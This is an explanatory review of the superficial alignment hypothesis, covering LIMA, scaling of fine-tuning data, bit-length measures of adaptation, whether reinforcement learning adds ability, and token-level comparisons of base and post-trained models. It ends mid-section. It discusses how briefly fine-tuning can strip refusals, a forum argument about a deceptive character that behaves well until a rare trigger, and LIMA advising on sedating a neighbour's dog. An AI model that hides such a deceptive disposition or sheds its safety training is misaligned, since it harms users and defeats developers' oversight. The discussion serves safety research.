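# Superficial alignment and reversion toward the pretraining distribution in larger language models

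## What the superficial alignment hypothesis says

According to the superficial alignment hypothesis, a large language model gains almost all of its knowledge and skill during pretraining, when it learns to predict text from a very large corpus. Post-training, which teaches the model to behave as an assistant, mostly picks out a style and format of response. Some researchers have since added the stronger claim that the assistant's behavior is easy to lose, that the model then goes back to behaving as it did after pretraining, and that larger models go back more readily. A good deal of AI safety depends on how much of this is true, because developers use post-training to teach models to refuse dangerous requests.

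### From text predictor to assistant

A language model processes text as tokens, chunks about the size of a short word. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Repeatedly picking a next token and appending it produces text. Pretraining adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make real documents as probable as possible. *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* (Lambert, 2026) puts the usual corpus at 5 to more than 50 trillion tokens, filtered from a pool ten to twenty times larger.

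Pretraining produces a base model, and the probabilities it gives to possible continuations are its pretraining distribution. A base model continues text, and nothing in its training marks a question as something to answer. Lambert gives Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base the opening "The president of the United States in 2006 was". The model names George W. Bush and then continues with the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona, as a page of political trivia might. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained version of the same model, names Bush, adds the dates of his two terms and stops.

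The gap is wider when the prompt is a request. In Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, described asking the base model GPT-3 to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old. The model might start with gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, because it predicts what would come next on a random web page. Fortune (2022) used the same request and expected GPT-3 to write more phrases like it. Such a continuation is a reasonable prediction, since many web pages list one question after another.

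Most developers combine several post-training methods. In supervised fine-tuning, they collect prompts with good responses and train the model to reproduce those responses, still by next-token prediction. In preference training, people (or, increasingly, other models) choose the better of two responses, and developers train the model to favor the kind that was chosen. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own responses, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. The score can come from a reward model, which is a second network trained to predict people's preferences, or, in mathematics and programming, from software that checks the final answer or runs tests.

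The two stages are less distinct than they used to be. Lambert notes that developers now improve the data mixture late in pretraining, which makes recent base models more flexible than GPT-3 was. So what a base model does depends partly on which model it is and when it was trained.

### Terms for measuring the change

KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For a post-trained model P and a base model Q, it is the average, over responses drawn from P, of log P(response) − log Q(response). Natural logarithms give the result in nats, and base-2 logarithms give it in bits. Suppose the base model starts its reply with "Sure" or "Sorry" with probability 0.5 each, while the post-trained model starts with "Sure" with probability 0.1 and "Sorry" with probability 0.9. The divergence is then 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) + 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5), or about 0.37 nats. Swapping the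 two models gives about 0.51 nats, so the direction matters when comparing figures.

KL divergence is also used in training. Reinforcement learning on preferences commonly maximizes the reward minus β times the divergence from a reference model, where β sets the strength of the penalty. Some of the closeness between a post-trained model and its starting point is therefore by design.

A low-rank update is a change to the weights that uses only a few dimensions. *LoRA* (Hu et al., 2021) introduced the standard form, which keeps a weight matrix W₀ of size d × k fixed and adds a product BA, where B is d × r, A is r × k, and the rank r is much smaller than d or k. This reduces the number of trainable values per matrix from d × k to r × (d + k) (*Bayesian-LoRA*, 2026). For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8, that means 65,536 values instead of about 16.8 million. A low-rank update can still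 be large, because multiplying B by a thousand makes the change a thousand times larger without altering its rank.

The harmful-compliance rate, which many papers call the attack success rate, is the share of harmful test requests that a model answers instead of refusing. A model that helps with 16 of 320 such requests has a rate of 5%. Another language model usually judges the replies. *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) instructs its judge to count a polite reply as compliance if it supplies the harmful help, and not to count a rude reply that withholds it. Because the rate measures only compliance, it doesn't distinguish an assistant that refuses a harmful request from a base model that responds by writing five more requests.

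### The wording of 2023

The idea is a little older than its name. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) introduced InstructGPT, a post-trained GPT-3, and suggested that post-training "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had but that users found hard to draw out with prompts. It argued that post-training had limited capacity to teach anything new because it used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining. This makes the idea plausible but doesn't prove it, since a small amount of well-chosen data can still teach a model something it lacked.

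Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) named and first stated the hypothesis in *LIMA*, where they also fine-tuned a base model on 1,000 examples. They wrote that "A model's knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", and that alignment teaches the model "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". A pretraining corpus contains forum quarrels, legal notices, recipes and patient explanations, and a base model can continue any of them. On this view, post-training teaches the model to stick to the patient explanations. Zhou and colleagues inferred that if alignment is largely a matter of style, developers could "sufficiently tune" a base model with "a rather small set of examples".

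The introduction to the same paper makes a weaker claim, that alignment *can be* a simple process of learning a style. One successful demonstration is enough to establish that. The formal definition is about what alignment does in general, so it needs much more evidence. In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) argue that the early evidence shows superficial means can align a model to some degree, but not how superficial alignment ordinarily is.

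Zhou and colleagues left most of the hypothesis's important terms undefined. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) single out "knowledge", "capabilities" and "subdistribution of formats", and propose to replace them with a measure of how much information it takes to adapt a model to a task.

"Capabilities" is probably the most troublesome of these terms. It is unclear whether a base model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts has the capability to solve it. A language model gives some probability to almost any string of tokens, including correct proofs, so "the base model could already produce it" is true of nearly everything. In *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, Li and Liu (2026) suggest asking instead what a model can produce within a realistic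 budget of samples and search, which they call its accessible support. Post-training elicits a capability when it makes responses inside this set more frequent, and creates one when it enlarges the set. Li and Liu accept that this distinction depends on the budget.

It is also unclear what counts as "format". Writing out the intermediate steps of a calculation looks like a format, but it can also change whether the final number is right. Zhou and colleagues began many of their training responses by acknowledging the question, and suspected that this consistent format helped the model form a chain of reasoning.

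The corollary can be read loosely or strictly. *MetaAI*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, calls the wording of the hypothesis "a bit vague", and its author adds in the discussion that "sufficiently" has no stated standard, so perhaps a model that responds safely four times in five would be good enough. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, read it far more strictly, as a claim that a small number of examples can *saturate* performance on a task, meaning that more examples would not improve it. The same experiment can therefore support the loose reading while counting against the strict one, which explains some of the published disagreement.

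Zhou and colleagues use "alignment" to mean everything that turns a base model into a useful assistant, and only 13 of their 1,000 training prompts were in any way toxic or malicious. In AI safety, the word usually refers to whether a system's behavior and goals are the ones its developers intended. Vergara-Browne and colleagues write "adapted" to avoid confusing the two meanings. A finding about chat style does not necessarily apply to refusals, let alone to goals.

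More recent versions differ in strength. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) makes the strong claim that pretraining limits what every later method can achieve, including reinforcement learning. Lambert's "Elicitation Theory" is close to this. It holds that post-training draws out the most useful part of what a base model has learned, though Lambert leaves open whether very large reinforcement learning runs do more than that. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) apply a similar idea to character. In their account, a model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, and post-training elicits and refines one of them, the Assistant. Refining a character can involve more change than picking a format.

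Li and Liu argue that the name of a training method is not enough to tell whether it adds new behavior to a model or amplifies existing behavior. Supervised fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions may add behavior that the base model could not practically reach, while reinforcement learning with a heavy KL penalty may only amplify what was already there.

### Five claims

None of these versions concerns what happens when someone trains the assistant further. That part of the debate owes most to Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, who argue that post-trained models tend to return to their pretraining distribution, a tendency they call elasticity, and that it grows with model size. Put together with the original hypothesis, this makes five claims, which people often treat as one:

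1. A model's abilities come from pretraining.
2. Post-training changes little in the model.
3. A little further training undoes the change.
4. What comes back is the pretraining distribution, and not some third state.
5. Larger models return more readily than smaller ones.

Raghavendra and colleagues had already split the original hypothesis into separate claims about knowledge, style and the number of examples. The longer list also needs to be split into separate claims, because each can be true while the next is false.

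Abilities can come from pretraining even when post-training changes a model's outputs a great deal. For example, a base model might solve a certain kind of problem once in a hundred attempts. Developers then reward correct answers with 1 and wrong ones with 0, and penalize divergence from the base model with β = 0.2. As Li and Liu explain, the best solution to this trade-off multiplies the base model's probability for each response by exp(reward/β) and rescales the total to one. Correct answers gain a factor of e⁵, about 148, before rescaling, and their share rises from 1% to about 60%. The ability came from pretraining, but the output distribution has moved by about 2.1 nats, and a user would mainly notice this change.

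Suppose that post-training changes only the first word of a model's reply to questions about picking locks, from "First" to "Sorry", and the rest of the refusal follows from that word. This change is very small, but it may still be hard to reverse. If the developers trained on thousands of varied requests, someone trying to remove the refusal might need thousands of examples too. Researchers therefore have to measure the size of a change separately from the effort needed to reverse it.

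Suppose instead that fine-tuning on a hundred examples of helpful answers about locks quickly removes the refusal. Asked the same question again, the model gives numbered steps and a friendly offer of further help, whereas the base model might have continued with the next post in a hobbyists' forum. The fine-tuned model no longer refuses but still behaves like an assistant, so it is in a third state, different from both the original aligned model and the base model. Reversion means that the whole output distribution moves back toward that of the base model, and a rise in the harmful-compliance rate is not enough to show this.

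Finally, suppose a small model returns exactly to its pretraining distribution after a hundred further examples, and a large model does so after ten thousand. Both models revert, but the large one reverts more slowly, which is the opposite of the claim about size.

Showing that an earlier claim in the list is false does not refute the later ones either. For example, post-training might teach a model many new facts, and a short further training run might still erase them.

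### Which studies bear on which claim

Experiments that fine-tune a base model on a few examples, and then on many more, mainly provide evidence about whether abilities come from pretraining. They cannot show by themselves how much changes inside the model, because training on a few examples for many steps may change the weights substantially.

Researchers can test whether post-training changes little by comparing a base model directly with its post-trained version. Some run both models over the same text and compare the probabilities they assign to each token. Others examine internal activations (the numbers a network computes on the way to its output) or measure how small a change to the weights can reproduce or remove a behavior. Removing a behavior also gives some evidence of how easily post-training can be undone, though editing a model's internals by hand differs from training it further.

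Mathematical theories try to derive reversion from assumptions about how models fit data, and some also predict that model size affects it. How well they support these claims depends on whether the assumptions hold for real models. Researchers can test for reversion directly by fine-tuning a model further. Counting lost refusals is enough to show that this undoes post-training. To show that the model returns to the pretraining distribution, researchers must also compare it with its own base model on a range of prompts largely unrelated to the behavior they removed.

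Testing the claim about size requires models from one family with the same post-training and the same further training, because comparing models that also differ in safety training would reveal little about the effect of size. Comparing training methods can then help show how general the results are. If safety training during pretraining, or a different kind of post-training, proves much harder to undo, then the fragility comes from the usual training methods rather than from language models in general.

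## How little data turns a base model into an assistant, and what more training adds

### A thousand examples

The superficial alignment hypothesis drew attention mainly because Zhou and colleagues built an assistant with so little data. They fine-tuned LLaMA 65B, a Meta base model with 65 billion weights, on 1,000 prompts with good responses, about 750,000 tokens in total. Most of the examples came from the internet: 400 answers from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, 200 how-to articles from wikiHow, and 150 stories and poems from Reddit. The researchers wrote 200 more responses and took the last 50 examples from a public collection of language tasks. The prompts covered many subjects, while the responses kept the even tone of a helpful assistant. The resulting model, LIMA, had no preference training or reinforcement learning.

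The researchers then gave 300 new prompts to LIMA and five other assistants, and crowd workers compared LIMA's response with each of the others. Alpaca 65B is the closest comparison, because it was fine-tuned from the same base model as LIMA, using 52,000 examples. OpenAI's DaVinci003 had been trained with reinforcement learning on human preferences. Google's Bard, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT-4 were commercial assistants of the time.

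| LIMA compared with | LIMA better (%) | Neither clearly better (%) | Other model better (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 65B | 53 | 21 | 26 |
| DaVinci003 | 44 | 21 | 35 |
| Bard | 33 | 25 | 42 |
| Claude | 24 | 22 | 54 |
| GPT-4 | 18 | 25 | 57 |

Adding the first two columns gives the paper's best-known figure, that LIMA's response was as good as GPT-4's or better in 43% of cases. *MetaAI*, the critical LessWrong post, objects to this sum because workers chose the middle option whenever neither response was *significantly* better, even if they did not find the two equal. Its author estimates that without ties LIMA would win 29% of comparisons with GPT-4 and 54% with DaVinci003.

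This is a fair objection to the claim that LIMA competed with GPT-4, but it doesn't affect the result against Alpaca, which lost two comparisons for every one it won despite having 52 times as much data. Another model had written Alpaca's examples, so the gap could reflect their quality. Zhou and colleagues tested quality and quantity separately on a 7-billion-weight LLaMA, with ChatGPT grading the responses for helpfulness. Increasing the number of well-chosen Stack Exchange examples up to sixteenfold didn't change the score, while dropping the quality filters lowered it by half a point on a six-point scale.

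None of LIMA's 1,000 training examples was a conversation, and in ten test chats the model failed on 15 of 42 turns. After the researchers retrained it with 30 conversations added, it failed on 1 of 46, and the share of excellent turns rose from 45.2% to 76.1%. Ten chats is a small test, but 30 conversations can hardly teach a model what a conversation is, so the base model must have learned most of that in pretraining.

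Zhou and colleagues ran no benchmarks of mathematics, programming or factual accuracy. A commenter on *MetaAI* defended them, arguing that human judgment is usually better than a benchmark, whose questions may have leaked into the training data. That may be true, but testing a hypothesis about where knowledge comes from requires measuring knowledge, which preference votes don't do.

The evidence on safety is even more limited. LIMA responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts, and to 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. It did worst when the intent was only implied. When a user planned to "slip something into" the food of a neighbor's barking dog, LIMA recommended a sedating allergy drug and gave guidelines for its use. *MetaAI* notes that the researchers chose most of the test prompts themselves and did not try them on the other assistants, so the 80% has no baseline.

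The post also argues that a small set of examples cannot determine whether a model is honest or harmless. A base model has learned from both honest and dishonest writers. An honest expert would write a thousand good answers, but so would a deceptive character waiting for the right moment to misbehave. Since every example fits both characters, fine-tuning on them does not rule out the deceptive one. The author thinks reinforcement learning could avoid this problem in theory, because it does not train the model simply to predict text.

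One commenter replied that the hypothesis was never meant as a guarantee of good behavior. Another distinguished two meanings of "99.7% aligned". It could mean that 99.7% of responses are good, which allows about one bad response in 300, or that we can be 99.7% confident that no input will ever produce a bad one. LIMA's results concern only the first meaning. The argument about deceptive characters seems to apply to datasets of any size, because a character who waits for a rare trigger fits a million good answers as well as it fits a thousand. The risk depends on how much probability the model still assigns to such characters after training, which nobody measured for LIMA.

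### What more examples add

To measure abilities directly, Raghavendra and colleagues fine-tuned base models from the Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion weights, on 100, 500, 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 examples, or as many as each dataset held. They tested the models on grade-school mathematics (the GSM8K benchmark), programming, following instructions with checkable constraints, and "multihop" questions, which require finding one fact to look up another.

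The scores followed a power law, P = a·D^(1/b), where P is the score in percent, D is the number of examples, and a and b are constants fitted to each model and task. For Llama-3 8B on mathematics, a is 19.47 and b is 7.66, which gives about 35% after 100 examples, 48% after 1,000 and 62% after 7,500, the whole training set. Each tenfold increase in data multiplies the score by about 1.35. For the same model on programming, b is 23.43, and ten times the data multiplies the score by only 1.10. No score can exceed 100%, so the law must eventually fail as data grows, but the curves did not level off in the way LIMA's helpfulness grades had.

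The results differ partly because the teams measured different things. Raghavendra and colleagues trained one copy of Llama-3 8B on LIMA's dataset and another on 1,000 mathematics problems. The LIMA copy solved 14.7% of GSM8K and the mathematics copy 46.5%. Yet when they had GPT-4o compare the two copies' responses to the same problems, using LIMA's instructions to judges, it rated the LIMA copy better 84.4% of the time and the mathematics copy better 0.24% of the time. Preference votes are not always this misleading, since GPT-4o did favor the more accurate model on multihop questions. But a polished wrong answer can evidently win a vote, so the flat curve in LIMA may show only that polish stops improving beyond some point.

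Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the fine-tuned models' wrong answers by type. Formatting mistakes mostly disappeared within the first 100 training examples, while reasoning mistakes kept declining until the data ran out. So the hypothesis describes the format of an answer well but its reasoning less well.

To test knowledge, the researchers collected 100 news events from after Llama-3 8B's pretraining cutoff. For each event, they wrote a direct question (which artist had the most-streamed song of 2023 on Spotify?) and a multihop question (who is that artist's father?). They tested both the base model and a version trained on older multihop questions, and supplied the news either by fine-tuning on it or by putting it in the prompt.

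| Questions answered correctly (%) | Before the news | After fine-tuning on it | With it in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, direct | 8 | 65 | 49 |
| Reasoning-trained model, direct | 32 | 81 | 86 |
| Base model, multihop | 12 | 37 | 34 |
| Reasoning-trained model, multihop | 27 | 55 | 71 |

Fine-tuning can clearly add facts, since it raised the base model's score on the direct questions from 8% to 65%. Raghavendra and colleagues also conclude that reasoning training helps a model absorb and use new knowledge, but the table supports the claim about using knowledge better than the claim about absorbing it. After fine-tuning on the news, the reasoning-trained model gained 28 points on multihop questions and the base model gained 25, so the reasoning-trained model mostly kept the lead it started with. With the news in the prompt, the gains were 44 and 22 points, so reasoning training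 did help the model use facts it was given there.

Based on these results, Raghavendra and colleagues call the hypothesis "at best, an over-simplification". That is fair to the version they test, in which pretraining supplies *all* knowledge and a few examples saturate performance. But Zhou and colleagues had written that knowledge comes "almost entirely" from pretraining, and a hundred headlines are little evidence against that. The result for reasoning is also ambiguous. A model whose score climbs from 35% to 62% over several thousand problems might be learning to reason, or becoming more consistent at something it could already do occasionally. The experiments can't distinguish the two because they used only supervised fine-tuning and did not count successes over many attempts.

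### Measuring adaptation in bits

To measure how much information adaptation takes, Vergara-Browne and colleagues define a task T as a set of inputs, a probability distribution over them, and a function that scores each answer. A program's score is its average over the inputs. The *complexity* of the task at score δ is the length in bits of the shortest program P that reaches it:

C(T_δ) = min { len(P) : score(P) ≥ δ }

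For grade-school mathematics at 90%, this program would presumably be very long, because it must handle English, planning and arithmetic by itself. A second quantity gives the program free access to a model's weights, θ:

C(T_δ | θ) = min { len(P) : score(P with access to θ) ≥ δ }

The difference between C(T_δ) and C(T_δ | θ) is the information the model contains about the task. The superficial alignment hypothesis then becomes the claim that, for many useful tasks, C(T_δ) is large and C(T_δ | θ) is small. The researchers see no principled cutoff for "small" or for a good enough score, so they plot the whole trade-off between length and score.

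No algorithm can compute the shortest length in general, but any working program gives an upper bound. The researchers therefore looked for short programs in three ways, each corresponding to an older argument for the hypothesis. The first kind of program contains a prompt, perhaps with a few worked examples, and leaves the weights unchanged. The second contains training examples and fine-tunes the model on them before answering. The third contains precomputed changes to the weights, such as a low-rank update. Prompts and training examples take up little room because the model itself compresses them. A token to which the model assigns probability q takes about −log₂ q bits, so a token with probability one half takes one bit and a token with probability one in a thousand takes about ten. The programs are Python scripts, and standard software libraries don't count toward their length.

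Without adaptation, the base models in the study solve between 2.6% and 29.6% of the grade-school math problems in GSM8K. A program of 4,358 bits brings Olmo3-32B, an open model with 32 billion weights, to 72.2%. The program is 545 bytes, about the length of a short paragraph, and most of it is ordinary code. The script for prompting takes 3,704 bits, which would leave about 650 for the compressed prompt. The script for fine-tuning on a few examples takes 2,832 bits, which would leave about 1,500 for the data. Neither is enough space to hold grade-school mathematics, so the model already had nearly all of it. Much longer programs, up to about the size of a photograph, raise the score only to 78.4%.

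By contrast, the pretrained version of SmolLM3, an open model with 3 billion weights, reaches its best GSM8K score, 58.4%, only with a program of about 5 × 10¹⁰ bits (6.2 gigabytes). After post-training, the model reaches 82.8%, and programs longer than about 10⁴ bits improve the score very little. Vergara-Browne and colleagues conclude that pretraining makes high scores possible and post-training greatly shortens the program needed to reach them. In their experiments, a 7-billion-weight Olmo3 reaches only 1.1% on GSM8K with random weights, against 67.6% after pretraining, which is strong evidence for the first claim.

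The 6.2-gigabyte program is about as large as the model, whose three billion weights at 16 bits each take up 4.8 × 10¹⁰ bits, or 6 gigabytes, so it presumably just stores a complete set of fine-tuned weights. The researchers estimate that the dataset used to train those weights contains roughly 3 × 10⁷ bits. A program that included the data and repeated the training should, in principle, do as well at less than a thousandth of the length. The true complexity could therefore be far below the reported figure, and the same is true of every figure in the study, because all of them are upper bounds.

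There are other reasons not to read too much into the drop after post-training. The post-training data for both SmolLM3 and Olmo3 included material based on the GSM8K training set, so some of the apparent elicitation may be practice for the test. The researchers added two other tasks to check for this. They also define pretraining as ending before "mid-training", which for SmolLM3 was a further 3.2 trillion tokens, so the comparison attributes the effects of mid-training to post-training. Post-training also raised the best score, as well as making the old scores easier to reach. SmolLM3's 82.8% is 24 points above anything the researchers could get from its pretrained version, so it is at least unproven that the pretrained version already had the ability behind those points.

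Vergara-Browne and colleagues answer Raghavendra and colleagues by building the target score into the definition. A base model may need almost no information to reach 72% and a great deal to reach 95%, and their version of the hypothesis is compatible with both. This settles much of the disagreement but weakens the claim. The measure also ignores the work of finding a program. Someone may have to try many prompts on a large dataset before finding a good one, but the measure includes only the length of that final prompt.

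### Whether reinforcement learning adds ability

Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 owe much of their skill to reinforcement learning with checkable answers. This method trains a model only on its own attempts, so it may just make the good ones more frequent. If so, the superficial alignment hypothesis applies to far more than chat style.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this with pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. Suppose a test has two problems and the base model solves each in 5% of attempts. After reinforcement learning, the model solves one in 90% of attempts and the other never. Its average score on a single attempt (pass@1) has risen from 5% to 45%, even though it can no longer solve the second problem. Pass@128 reveals this loss, because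 in 128 attempts the base model is almost certain to solve both problems (1 − 0.95¹²⁸ is about 99.9% for each), while the trained model still solves only one.

Yue and colleagues found much the same pattern in real models. They compared Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 base models, of 7 to 32 billion weights, with versions trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics. The trained models solved more problems at k = 1, but the base models caught up somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-weight base model solved about 9% more problems at k = 128. The base models could also solve nearly all the problems that the trained models could. Tests on programming and on problems with images gave similar curves, though most of the starting models in those tests had already had some post-training before reinforcement learning.

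A base model might reach the right answer to a math problem by luck if it tries often enough. To check, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning for 25 GSM8K problems that the base model solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts. They found at least one valid solution for 24 of them. Lucky guesses are even less likely in programming, where code must pass a set of tests. Their evidence that the trained model's reasoning was already probable under the base model is weaker, because it comes from two competition problems.

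They also tested distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's written reasoning, and it raised the score at every k. So their results support the claim that reinforcement learning adds no ability, but count against extending that claim to all post-training.

Critics of the study argue that a model can learn something new even as its pass@k falls. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems through training and found that a noticeable share of those the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, while others stopped being solvable. The total can therefore fall even as the model solves new problems. When the researchers limited training to problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on hard benchmarks. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) attributes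 the losses to problems the base model solves only occasionally, on which training can push the model toward a common approach and away from the rare correct one. If so, the shrinkage is a defect of current training methods and might be fixable.

There is still reason to expect few gains, because a problem with no correct attempt gives the training nothing to reinforce, and those are the problems that would require a new ability. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) explains this obstacle and argues that a suitable curriculum can get around it. Longer training may also get around it. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports gains of 54.8% on logic puzzles and 14.7% on mathematics for a model of 1.5 billion weights, but gains in average score don't show whether the solutions are new. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) cites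 other work on prolonged training that found behaviors the base model failed to produce under extensive sampling. It adds that pass@k doesn't show which strategy a model used, and that it is usually unclear whether a new behavior was absent before or merely improbable.

Several teams have tested whether reinforcement learning gives models new ability to combine skills. In *OMEGA* (2025), models trained with reinforcement learning on separate mathematical skills did well on each skill, but mostly failed when a problem required two together and scored near zero when it required an unfamiliar strategy. *Select and Improve* (2026) trained models on chains of three to five linked problems. The models improved a lot if earlier fine-tuning had included two-problem chains, but otherwise did not improve. *Composition-RL* (2026) used two-problem chains in the reinforcement learning itself, and a 4-billion-weight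 model then scored 69.4% on three-problem chains, compared with 40.3% after training on ordinary problems. So reinforcement learning seems able to extend a way of combining skills that the model has started to learn, but it is less clear that it can create a new one. Yuan and colleagues have reported that it can, and *Select and Improve* acknowledges that this conflicts with its own results.

Two studies from October 2026 break the gains down further. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared 20 models trained by reinforcement learning with their starting models and divided each change in score into three parts. *Finishing* is answering within the token limit. *Reliability* is being right once finished. *Reach* is success on problems that the starting model completed eight times and got wrong every time, minus the reverse. Under tight limits of 4,000 or 8,000 tokens, finishing accounted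 for about 82% of the change, and most of this advantage vanished when the starting models were given more tokens. Under generous limits, the gain came mainly from reliability.

Reach accounted for at most 2.1 percentage points of improvement, although eight failed attempts are weak evidence that a model cannot solve a problem. Yang also rechecked 144 physics problems that only the trained models had solved, and only 3.5% of these successes held up. The starting models had already learned long reasoning through distillation, so the study provides little evidence about how much reinforcement learning can improve a true base model.

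Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, started from a base model, Qwen3-4B-Base. Reinforcement learning raised its score on 120 hard competition problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. The researchers then had the base model write the solutions, but substituted the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' first choices differed. This happened at about 4% of positions and recovered 90.5% of the gain. Making the base model start with "Alright" recovered 35%. Sampling from a sharpened version of the base model's own distribution, in which likely responses become likelier still, brought no consistent gain. So reinforcement learning did more than raise the odds of what the base model already did most. It led the trained model to make a small number of choices that the base model usually would not, and the base model could carry on from there.

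The evidence so far mostly supports Yue and colleagues' view that typical reinforcement learning runs stay within the base model's abilities, and their critics' view that this limit is not absolute. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found 29 GSM8K problems that a small model got right only after reinforcement learning, but the base model solved all of them within 64 samples. When another training run continued for 2,000 steps past an apparent plateau, however, accuracy rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, which the paper describes as a modest real gain in reasoning. A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), describes a similar consensus that reinforcement learning sharpens what a model can already do but may unlock new behavior near the edge of its competence.

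Part of the dispute is about how many attempts a model should be allowed, and Li and Liu's distinction between eliciting and creating a capability also depends on that number. Yue and colleagues consider 128 or 1,024 attempts realistic, which is reasonable for a school problem with an answer key. It is less reasonable for a long proof or a week of programming, where errors compound across steps and it is hard to pick out the one good attempt. A model that succeeds at each of 20 steps half the time will complete the whole task about once in a million attempts. If its success rate at each step rises to 95%, it will complete the task 36% of the time. Measured by pass@1,024, that is a new ability, even though the base model could already do each step half the time. The models in these studies have at most 32 billion weights, so the results may not carry over to the much larger training runs of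 the leading developers.

### Abilities and dispositions

Claim 1, that a model's abilities come from pretraining, holds up best for grade-school mathematics and general conversation, where a few hundred bytes or a few dozen examples can bring out most of the skill. It isn't true of everything a model can do, because fine-tuning can add facts and distillation can add ways of reasoning. For long tasks, whether an ability came from pretraining may be the wrong question, because an ability that almost never appears is useless until training makes it reliable.

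Alignment would not necessarily be fragile even if the claim were entirely true. An ability is something a model can do under some suitable prompt, so finding one short program that draws it out is enough to show that a base model has it. A disposition, such as refusing to help with weapons, is what the model does across all prompts, including those from people trying to change it. Showing that a refusal is robust would therefore require showing that no short program removes it.

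In the notation of Vergara-Browne and colleagues, C(refuse | base model) measures how hard it is for developers to make a base model refuse, and C(comply | post-trained model) measures how hard it is for someone else to remove that refusal. These are different tasks conditioned on different weights, so a small value for one does not limit the other.

Prompting shows the difference between a model's ability and its tendency. If a 545-byte program uses a prompt to bring Olmo3-32B to 72%, deleting the prompt immediately returns the model to its original behavior. The model keeps the *ability* because its weights never changed, and the next user can draw it out again. But the *tendency* to solve problems that way lasts only as long as the prompt does. Fine-tuning writes the tendency into the weights, where it may last longer, and how much longer depends on the training and on what someone does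 to the model next. Vergara-Browne and colleagues suggest using their measure to assess how much easier a set of released weights makes an unsafe task. Applied to a model before and after safety training, it would measure how much protection the training provided.

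## Token-by-token comparisons of base and post-trained models

Test scores measure only indirectly how much post-training changes a model. A more direct method is to give the same text to a base model and its post-trained version and compare the probabilities they assign to the next token. Suppose the text is a question about small dogs, followed by the start of a reply, "Thank you for asking! The". If both models assign the same probabilities, post-training has had no effect at this position. The researcher then adds the next token of the reply and compares again, repeating this until the reply ends.

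The result of a token-by-token comparison depends on the text the models are given. The KL divergence between two models over whole responses is the sum of the divergences at each position, averaged over responses generated by the post-trained model. Some researchers use such responses, while others use harmful answers to show how the post-trained model would behave after text it would almost never generate. In both cases the base model is given the same preceding tokens as the post-trained model, so it never continues from tokens it generated itself.

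### How often the two models agree

*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) compared base and post-trained models on 1,000 prompts. The post-trained model wrote each response, always choosing its most probable token, and the researchers checked how the base model ranked that token. They call a position *unshifted* if the base model also ranks the token first, *marginal* if it ranks the token second or third, and *shifted* if it ranks the token lower. For Llama-2 7B and its chat version, 77.7% of positions were unshifted, 14.5% marginal and 7.8% shifted. Two other pairs of models, whose post-training was only supervised fine-tuning, had similarly few shifted positions.

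The shifted tokens were mostly words that set a tone or organize a reply, such as "Thank", "However", "Here" and "Remember", and words of caution or refusal, such as "cannot" and "sorry". Tokens that stated facts, such as the name and weight of a dog breed, were mostly unshifted. The two models differed less as a response went on. Soon after the fifth token, the post-trained model's choice ranked on average within the base model's top five.

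This is good evidence that the facts in ordinary answers come from pretraining, but weaker evidence that post-training changes little. In a 200-token response, 7.8% is about 16 positions where the base model would probably have written something else, and its response would diverge after the first of them. Some agreement is also inevitable, because any two competent models will follow "United" with "States" in most contexts. The 77.7% would be easier to interpret alongside the same figure for two unrelated models.

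Lin and colleagues' measure is based on token ranks, so it also misses changes in probability that leave the ranks the same. Suppose the base model gives its top token a probability of 0.9 at each of 20 positions, and the post-trained model gives the same tokens 0.99. The measure would count all 20 positions as unshifted. But if both models sample from these probabilities, the base model will produce that exact run of tokens 12% of the time and the post-trained model 82% of the time.

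*OOD-MMSafe* (2026) studied models that process images as well as text, and found that the tokens safety training shifts most had more to do with format in more capable models. This is weak evidence that larger models are more superficially aligned, because capability is a poor stand-in for size, since a new small model can outperform an old large one.

### A prompt in place of training

If post-training mainly gives a model a style of responding, a prompt might produce that style too. Lin and colleagues placed URIAL, a fixed prompt of about 670 words, before every question to a base model. It describes the role of a helpful and responsible assistant and gives three sample questions with answers. The answers start warmly, list numbered points and end with a summary. One question asks how best to torture a friend who stole money, and the sample answer comforts the user, explains what is wrong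 with the idea and suggests something constructive.

GPT-4 and ChatGPT then graded the responses from 1 to 5 on six qualities, including safety. The table shows the average over all six, with the safety score in parentheses.

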